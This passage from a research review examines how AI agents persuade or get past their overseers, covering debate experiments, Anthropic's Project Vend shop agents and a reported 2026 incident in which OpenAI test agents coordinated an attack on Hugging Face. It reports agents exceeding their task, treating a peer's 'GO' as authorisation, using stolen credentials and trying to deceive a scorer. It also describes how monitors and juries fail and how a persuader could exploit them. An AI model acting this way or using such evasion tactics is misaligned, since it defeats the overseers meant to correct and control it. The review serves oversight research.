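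The size of that shift is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and none of the four techniques had a significant effect alone. The researchers also first tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if it swayed at least one of them and pushed none the other way, so the result concerns rhetoric that had already worked on a model. This procedure is less artificial than it looks, because a persuader could screen arguments the same way.

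Recognising the manipulation seemed to help. Participants who could tell which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants could tell. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Neither comparison proves that a warning or a checklist would work, since more careful readers may do better for other reasons.

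Verdicts were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the experiment used only four stories, and that debater always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. The two figures average 52%, so people who read these debates chose between the two suspects barely better than chance.

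With an AI judge, the advantage went to the second speaker instead. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other contested questions before Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of six pairings. This is easy to fix by having the debaters write each round at the same time and the judge read the debate in both orders, as in several of the experiments above.

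That study also found a problem that is harder to design around. After reading a description of the judge's outlook, debaters often chose to defend the position that would suit the judge over the one they had favoured when asked beforehand. They were more persuasive when they argued for their original position, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. But if both debaters try to please the judge, the judge may never hear the case against its own view.

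### Letting the debaters change their minds

Debaters who must defend a fixed answer can't concede a good point. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. The two models looked for the exact point where their reasoning diverged, called the *crux*, instead of debating, and either could adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, a much weaker judge gave a verdict.

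| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Judges were more than twice as accurate with debate as without it, but debate also made their task easier. Unaided judges had to choose among all the answers, while debate left only two, one of which was right. Guessing between those two would have scored 50%, so on average the judges learned nothing from the debates beyond which two answers to consider. They did better when the models argued separately without attacking each other.

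Disagreement resolution did best, but mostly by taking the decision away from the judge. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreements checked. Since the final accuracy was 62.1%, the models must have settled on a wrong answer more than a third of the time. A developer who knew which model was generally better and always took its answer would have scored 64.6%.

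Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If one of them is not, it only has to persuade its partner, because the judge will approve whatever the two agree on. The method therefore offers little protection against a persuader. It looks promising as a way to get better answers from honest models, especially when the judge is very weak. With stronger judges, debate was ahead by about three points.

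### What separates the successes from the failures

Debate has worked most reliably when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Many overseers lack information in the same way, because an agent may have read files or web pages that its monitor never saw. But the judges in the story experiments could trust the quotations, because software had checked them against the text. Without such a check, critics can bluff, as they did in the training experiments. An overseer would need an equivalent check, such as access to the agent's original logs.

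When no information is hidden from the judge, at least one debater has to be more accurate than the judge for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues' results fit this well, though they had only five pairings. But this isn't enough, because in Jiang and colleagues' debates one model was right every time, and the judges still did no better than chance on average.

The other requirement is a judge that can tell which debater is right. Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and the judge with its reasoning turned off all either gained too little from a critic or were easily misled by one. But a judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from debate and can lose accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large, though they call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. Their human participants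 don't fit the pattern neatly, since they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5 and still improved.

A developer can test for some of this in advance. Elasky and colleagues recommend using cases with known answers to check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge still does its own checking after hearing from the critic. A single test before training would not be enough for models that have trained against the judge, because their behavior can change during training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic at first conceded when it was wrong but learned not to as training went on.

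## What has been observed outside experiments

In an experiment, the researcher guarantees the persuader ten turns. Outside experiments, how much an agent can say to its overseer depends on how a developer connects them, and many setups don't allow a conversation. The best-documented cases of agents talking at length are a shop that Anthropic ran with an AI manager and a July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI organised an attack on another company.

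### Which overseers hold conversations

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before the incident monitors read agents' reasoning in many of the company's most advanced training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The alerts go to researchers and security engineers rather than to the agent, so the agent has no message to reply to.

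Judges that grade work during training typically read a finished attempt and return a score. A model can still persuade such a judge by putting its argument in the attempt. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists persuading a grader model as a known form of reward hacking. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the solver learned to write fake commentary for a judge it never conversed with.

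Reviewers such as the one in Codex fall somewhere in between. Each review is separate, but a blocked agent can try again, so a series of reviews can resemble a slow conversation. Such exchanges are probably rare, because the reviewer denied very few requests in OpenAI's sample, but an agent that works for days could still have many.

Two-way dialogue is normal when agents delegate. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch subagents and exchange messages with them, and a manager agent does most of its work by talking to the agents under it.

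One-way monitoring thus covers most of the coding work that agents do inside OpenAI. The same may not be true of AI judges in general, such as those that screen job applicants or handle complaints. Knowing how much work a company monitors is also not enough to determine how many of its overseers will hear an appeal.

### A manager agent that usually said yes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude named Claudius. In the first phase, staff talked Claudius into selling goods at a substantial loss. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval, and discussed strategy with him in a chat channel.

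Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of giveaways halved. But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale rather than part of it. The manager approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred.

That figure doesn't show that Claudius persuaded its manager. Codex's reviewer approved an even larger share of the requests it saw, and most of those were presumably harmless. Some of the shop's customers probably deserved their refunds too. Anthropic counted approvals and refusals but not how many refusals the manager later reversed, so nobody can calculate a flip rate from its figures. There is better evidence of the manager's poor judgement in the shop's finances, since Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

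Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to this. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. The manager cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had not needed to persuade its manager, because the manager had missed the same problem. A jury has the same weakness when its members make the same mistakes.

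Claudius and the manager agent could also reinforce each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the two had chatted all night, congratulating each other in increasingly mystical terms. Firmer instructions stopped this. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer helped the business more than the manager did.

People also bypassed the manager by challenging its authority. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop in their newsroom in late 2025. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, the manager stopped a promotion that made everything free, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. A reporter then showed Claudius forged company papers in which a board suspended all for-profit sales and the manager's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed the news on, and the manager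 stood down.

Something similar had happened at Anthropic during a vote on the manager's name. One employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted led Claudius to announce that a staff member was now the chief executive, and the people running the project had to reinstate Seymour Cash. In these episodes, a person did the persuading, and Claudius either believed what it was told or passed it on to the manager. They are better evidence that people can influence one agent through another than that agents persuade each other unprompted.

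### How the July 2026 incident began

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, acted without human direction. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents said to one another. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had found a way to post to a shared board, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an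 unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers by other means, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check. Because the agents were trying to deceive an overseer they had only imagined, the incident is evidence about how agents influence their peers rather than how they persuade overseers.

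### Objections, a "GO" and a veto

The agents developed a small vocabulary for working together. HOLD asked others to wait, GO released them and VETO ruled a step out.

OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused. In its reasoning, it wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and noted that its instructions covered only the software in its task. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as "GO authorization" and carried on, although the other agent had no power to authorise anything.

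A peer's message could also restrain an agent. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, flagged an ethical concern, and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea. However, the first agent identified the objector in its notes as 38148C, apparently the same agent whose discoveries had made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

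In another case, Wijk and colleagues found an agent that treated silence as permission. It announced a risky step, gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

Few agents are known to have refused outright. OpenAI quotes two that declined to take part after reading the board, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided to take no part, and another that kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

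Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Some of the few dozen others may have been busy with other projects or have stopped running, so not joining does not necessarily mean an agent objected.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others treated the board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there.

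The clearest attempts to argue an agent out of its position concerned whether it should risk its own run for the group. The agents could learn how the test worked from some experiments, but whichever agent ran one would probably ruin its own chances. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer replied that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chance of passing, and that the result could help hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against the idea, but that "continuity and fairness says go".

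Another agent had a very large budget left and worried that stopping early would lose it its own chance. After its peers urged it to make the sacrifice, it concluded that doing so was "rational". The investigators could not determine how that experiment went and did not confirm that KAM1196A kept its promise.

Unlike some of the others, the agent that had thought of these experiments put its own task ahead of the group. It prepared to run its own experiment, decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

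### Persuasion, deference or a shared aim

The published GO exchange supports a weaker claim than the one Robinson and colleagues make in their study of advisers, where they interpret it as maliciously aligned agents persuading others to do damage. A bare GO gives no reasons, so an argument can hardly have persuaded the agent that received it, and nothing in the exchange shows that the sender's aims differed from everyone else's.

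Deference fits better, because the agent described the message as an authorisation. But this agent had wanted to run the code before it had any doubts, so the GO may only have removed its hesitation. It might well have gone ahead without hearing from anyone, since Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns very rarely limited what agents did.

KAM1196A's case looks more like persuasion, since its peer gave reasons and KAM1196A repeated them in its own reasoning. But an earlier promise and a sense of duty to the group also gave it reason to go along. When it first agreed, it had written, "We should obey collective."

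A shared aim explains much of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications. Reading the board may still have influenced these agents, because an agent that wanted to fool the scorer might never have thought of attacking Hugging Face otherwise.

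Precedent probably mattered too. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that the attack could work. This resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but a successful demonstration also gives any agent with the same aim a better reason to join. One agent's reasoning combined both motives: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and copies may reach the same conclusion from the same facts without influencing each other. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the training could explain why agents took their peers' requests as instructions. If so, the agents may have obeyed a GO out of a habit that served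 them well in training, where the message would have come from a legitimate fellow agent.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response, at least 19 agents adopted a method for signing their messages. A signature could show which agent had sent a GO, but not whether that agent had the authority to give it.

### How far the record can be trusted

The GO exchange shows that an agent can accept a peer's word as permission for something it has just called unauthorised. It doesn't show how often this happens, which would require a count of all agents that objected and then came under pressure from a peer, including those that kept to their objection. It also doesn't show why this happens, because nobody withheld the GO from an otherwise identical agent for comparison.

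The published evidence has also been filtered. OpenAI chose which reasoning to quote. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts covering nearly all of the board's activity, but OpenAI allowed them only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not release the prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders can't check whether anything in it made a peer's orders look legitimate.

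The rate at which agents joined is a poor guide to how OpenAI's products would behave, because the company had left out many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test, adding the standing instructions and software from its products made the models less likely to attack systems outside their task, in some cases by a factor of at least 100.

OpenAI also ran its action reviewer on transcripts from the incident, and in these preliminary trials it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

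Both overseers read transcripts of agents that had not been interacting with them. These agents had gone to great lengths to satisfy a scorer they had only imagined, so they might have written very differently for a reviewer that could block them.

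## Defences that have been tested, and what they cost

A developer can limit what an agent says to its overseer, give the overseer an adviser, train the overseer to keep its position under pressure, or consult several overseers at once. Most of these defences make persuasion less successful, but they also tend to make the overseer worse at something else, usually at accepting an honest correction. Very few of the tests used a persuader that knew about the defence and could adapt to it, so the published results are probably close to the best case for these defences.

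### Limits on the conversation

The simplest limit is to have the judge give one verdict and never discuss it. *Jagged Judges*, a paper from a team at Meta, suggests that most judges already work this way and probably never hear an objection. A persuader can't wear down such a judge over ten turns, but it can still put its whole argument into the work it submits. The drawback is that the judge never hears about its mistakes. When challenged, Dutta and Moharir's judges gave up wrong verdicts slightly more readily than right ones, and a one-verdict rule would have prevented both kinds of change.

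Sending each appeal to a fresh judge keeps some of the benefit of a second look, and the new judge has no earlier verdict to defend or abandon. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, using a fresh judge made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much firmer and GPT-5.1 slightly less firm, so a developer would have to test the model it plans to use. A fresh judge also lacks the first judge's reasons for its decision. It can't count the agent's earlier attempts either, so OpenAI's software automatically stops Codex after repeated denials.

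OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a narrower kind of appeal, in which a user can approve a single retry of one denied action. The reviewer then reconsiders the action, knowing that the user has approved it, and can still refuse. The new information in the second review is the user's approval rather than another argument from the agent.

Withholding the reasons for a denial would hamper honest agents as well as persuaders. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases after a denial with reasons. None of this evidence comes from an agent that was trying to argue its way past the limits.

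### Overseers that never read the agent's explanations

Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what the agent wrote about those commands or what they returned. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the commands' results, the monitor got worse at catching real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

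Anthropic thinks that a longer transcript lets the agent's own framing influence the verdict more. That is plausible, but the first alternative added two kinds of text at once, and Anthropic gives no figures for it. The comparison therefore can't show how much harm the agent's explanations did by themselves. The agents in those sessions were also mostly overeager and had no reason to deceive a monitor.

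The monitor mainly loses information about where the details in a command came from. If an agent cancels a job by its ID number, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. It also doesn't see any good reason the agent may have given for an odd-looking command.

The monitor works in two stages. A quick first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. For each flagged action, the model then reasons through the same transcript before deciding. This second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which shows that a model can reach a lenient verdict without a persuader. The overeager set contained only 52 actions, so the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

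Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic brought in for two weeks, came closest to being an informed opponent. Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions to find where the monitor failed, and told Anthropic which ones had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The monitor now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

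Apollo's attacks were actions rather than arguments, and the second set was the same before and after the changes, so no one had adapted it to the stronger monitor. Anthropic improved the monitor mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. This is still instructive because it gave the monitor some of the information it had lacked without relying on the agent's own account.

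OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, reads the agent's visible progress updates and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads the agent's account of what happened.

One published test doesn't settle which design is better, because the models it compared differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks without a monitor. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models working under Claude Code's monitor, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol working under OpenAI's reviewer. Without a monitor, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so Claude Code's monitor had little left to block. Without its reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol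 had a rate of 19.03%, so OpenAI's reviewer removed more than two-thirds of the successes. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model and had not adapted them to either defence.

Agents that work together need to read each other's prose, so it can't be removed. Claude Code's monitor instead checks work as it passes between them. It reviews a task when the main agent delegates it, while it's still possible to tell that the agent, not the user, came up with it. When the subagent finishes, the monitor reads everything the subagent did. If something looks wrong, the monitor passes the results on with a warning, and the main agent has to decide how to treat them.

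### A third model that advises the target

A developer can add a language model, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a *warden*, to follow the conversation. After each message from the persuader, the warden either sends the target a private note or stays silent. It can't block anything, and it doesn't see the persuader's private reasoning.

The researchers tested the warden with 120 people. Each person made four decisions while talking to an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to open to a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Gemini 3 Flash played the adviser, and the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the warden. The researchers also simulated 14 scenarios with language models as targets, using seven model families.

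| Target | Persuader succeeded, no warden | Persuader succeeded, with warden | Right decisions lost when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| Language models | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

In tests with people, the warden helped least in the hiring scenario, where the persuader's success fell by 19 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other three scenarios, it fell by 38 to 45 points. False alarms also varied by scenario. In hiring, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. In the file scenario, it made people less willing to share a folder, but they usually offered the specific files instead, which is not a bad outcome.

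Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, the warden prevents more mistakes than it causes only when at least about a fifth of advisers are manipulative (8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) = 0.20). For the simulated targets, the threshold is about 40%. If only one adviser in a hundred is manipulative, the warden is worth having only if being manipulated is at least about 24 times as harmful as wrongly distrusting an honest adviser. That could easily be true for an overseer guarding a company's servers, but probably isn't for one sorting routine requests.

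In the simulations, even the weakest warden, which was the same model as the target, cut the persuader's success from 34.7% to 13.5%. A mid-sized warden cut it to 12.8%, and one as capable as the persuader cut it to 10.8%. So a model that gives in to manipulation as a participant in a conversation can often spot it when its only job is to watch. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues' agents rated bad advice as harmful when asked, but followed it when nobody asked.

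The persuader's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed warning with no explanation than when it could send full notes. Telling the target to be sceptical, with no warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

The persuader was not trying to persuade the warden. The warden's notes were private, and there is no mention of another reader in the persuader's published instructions. The warden sees every message, so a persuader that knew about it could write to persuade both the warden and the target. The simulated targets followed the warden's advice very closely, so persuading the warden might be enough to persuade the target. Two of the simulated scenarios are close to AI oversight: in one, a contained AI asks its safety operator for internet access, and in the other, a researcher presses a safety reviewer to release a model. Repeating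 those two with a persuader that knows about the warden would be a much harder test.

### Training a model to hold firm

Some researchers have tried to change the model being persuaded. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD from 2,246 multiple-choice questions, some about academic knowledge and others about which of several responses is safe. After giving its first answer, the model faced three turns of argument for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. The messages used one of six styles of appeal or simply repeated the claim.

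The researchers tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that gave way almost every time. One was an instruction to be cautious and weigh the evidence. The other two used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. In the first version, the better reply always rejected a misleading argument. The second version, which they call Holistic DPO, added examples in which the better reply accepted a valid correction.

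| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Cautious instruction | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Trained only to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

A model trained only for resistance almost never changed its judgements about safety, whether they were right or wrong. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that measured only how well it withstood misleading arguments.

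Holistic DPO did much better. Tan and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on the safety questions after misleading pressure from 4.21% to 76.54%. Training also raised the model's accuracy before any pressure from 72% to 89%, which accounts for about 15 of those 72 points. The remaining gain in firmness is still large, and receptivity barely fell.

The same training helped far less on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers. Its accuracy before pressure also barely changed, from 37.4% to 37.5%. Training may have taught the model more about which responses are safe, giving it something to check an argument against, but no new chemistry or law. This is a guess from one small model, though later work points the same way.

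The persuasive messages in DuET-PD were written in advance, mostly by GPT-4o-mini. Training used the same styles of appeal as the test, but on different questions. The results therefore don't show how the trained model would do against a persuader that changed its approach when its appeals stopped working.

### When firmness lowers accuracy

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, checked whether other remedies have the same drawback. They gave 23 open models questions from three benchmarks, then told each model that its peers all agreed on a different answer, which was sometimes wrong and sometimes right. They tested five instructions meant to reduce conformity, four from earlier papers and one of their own, and measured both resistance and receptivity.

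On every benchmark, instructions that made models better at keeping right answers (resistance) also made them worse at giving up wrong ones (receptivity). Plotted on these two measures, the five instructions and the case with no instruction fell close to a single downward-sloping line. Reflection, the strongest of the published methods, raised resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers wrote their own instruction specifically to avoid this trade-off, telling the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but its results fell on the same line.

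An example with 100 questions shows how this can make a model less accurate. Suppose that the peers disagree with the model on all 100. On 40 the model is right and the peers are wrong, and on the other 60 it is the other way round. With no instruction, the average model in this study kept 74.9% of its right answers and corrected 59.6% of its wrong ones. With Reflection the figures become 82.8% and 44.3%:

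| | Right answers kept, of 40 | Wrong answers corrected, of 60 | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Reflection | 33 | 27 | 60 |

The firmer model keeps three more right answers but misses nine more corrections. If it had been right at first on 75 of the 100 questions, Reflection would have raised the final score from 71 to 73. The gains and losses cancel out when the model is right in about 66% of its disputes.

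How much firmness helps a model depends on how often it is right when somebody disagrees with it, which can be very different from how often it is right in general. A firm model will do badly with colleagues who object only when they have found a mistake, because they will mostly be correct. Firmness helps a good monitor deal with an agent that contests every block, because most of the agent's objections will be wrong. The same model could therefore need to be firmer as a monitor than as a teammate.

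Asking the model to reason through the question before answering was a partial exception. On the 20 MMLU subjects whose answers can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the general pattern, which is a reason for caution, but an outside rater who knew only the criterion sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. Reasoning helps only if the model can work out the answer correctly, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that these models mostly got wrong, it lowered receptivity, as the other defences did.

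Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why the trade-off is so hard to avoid. Suppose a developer wants a filter that lets a model correct its mistakes but stops it from abandoning right answers. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes must be able to tell whether the first answer was right. A system that could do this reliably would have little need to consult anyone else.

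The filter can therefore be only as good as the model's knowledge of its own accuracy, which Hu measured. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the best available signal, such as the model's confidence, ranked the correct one higher between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of the harmful changes, but only by also blocking most of the good ones. The models' written reasons for changing their answers did not help at all in distinguishing harmful changes from good ones.

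Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity along the direction that best distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together, as they had with Hussain and Nielbo's instructions.

According to Hu, it helps to have information from outside the exchange, such as a search result or an independent check. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers were divided.

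Neither study involved much persuasion. Hussain and Nielbo used scripted peers, and Hu's models were shown only how many peers had chosen each answer and sometimes how confident they were. Real arguments contain claims that a target can check, so a good overseer might separate right from wrong better than these results suggest, but a skilled persuader might also make claims that are hard to check. Neither study tested a persuader informed of the remedy, so the results don't show which effect would be larger.

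### Juries that warn and juries that vote

If an overseer needs outside information, other judges are an obvious source. Their disagreement can mark a case as doubtful, or their votes can decide it.

The first use has the better evidence. In Meta's study, verdicts were most likely to change when the nine judges had disagreed before any pressure, and this link was almost as strong under the adaptive persuader as under the scripts. A developer could therefore send split cases to a person before anyone starts arguing. This requires several judges for every case, and a person's time for the split ones.

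There is at least some evidence for this defence from a test with a persuader that adapted to the judge's replies. But that persuader didn't know about the screening and had no chance to influence the first votes. An agent that knew humans didn't review unanimous cases could try to make its work look uncontroversial from the start.

Voting has done less well. *SLMJury* had 16 small models judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, given the reference answers. It then tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Over 64,824 judgements, that is about 39 more correct verdicts for three times as many model calls. Some juries did worse than the best single judge.

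Three judges that are each right 89% of the time would reach about 96.6% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. In one study, the judges made the same mistakes, so nearly all of that gain was lost. The study suggests choosing judges with different weaknesses, but notes that a developer would need to know in advance which cases each one gets wrong.

Letting the judges confer reduced accuracy. Even the best debate among judges was 0.77 points less accurate than the same model judging alone. When the three judges were different models, accuracy was 3.29 points below that of the strongest of them. The researchers suggest that a confidently wrong judge can persuade a correct one to change its answer, so it seems safer to have judges vote without conferring.

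The *SLMJury* experiments did not include a persuader, but Meta's results give a rough idea of what one might do. Suppose that an agent argues separately with each of three judges that have all blocked its action, and that the judges give way independently. Grok, the weakest of the three persuaders Meta tested, changed about 36% of verdicts, so it would overturn a majority decision about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 changed about 65%, so it would overturn the majority about 72% of the time. A majority vote is therefore worse than a single judge when the persuader succeeds against each judge more than half the time.

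A stricter rule would let the action run only if all three judges approved it. GPT-5.4 would then succeed about 27% of the time and Grok about 5%. False alarms would increase, since any one judge could block a harmless action. Both success rates are also too low, because Meta's persuaders tended to succeed and fail on the same verdicts. If several judges share that pattern, an argument that works on one will often work on the others.
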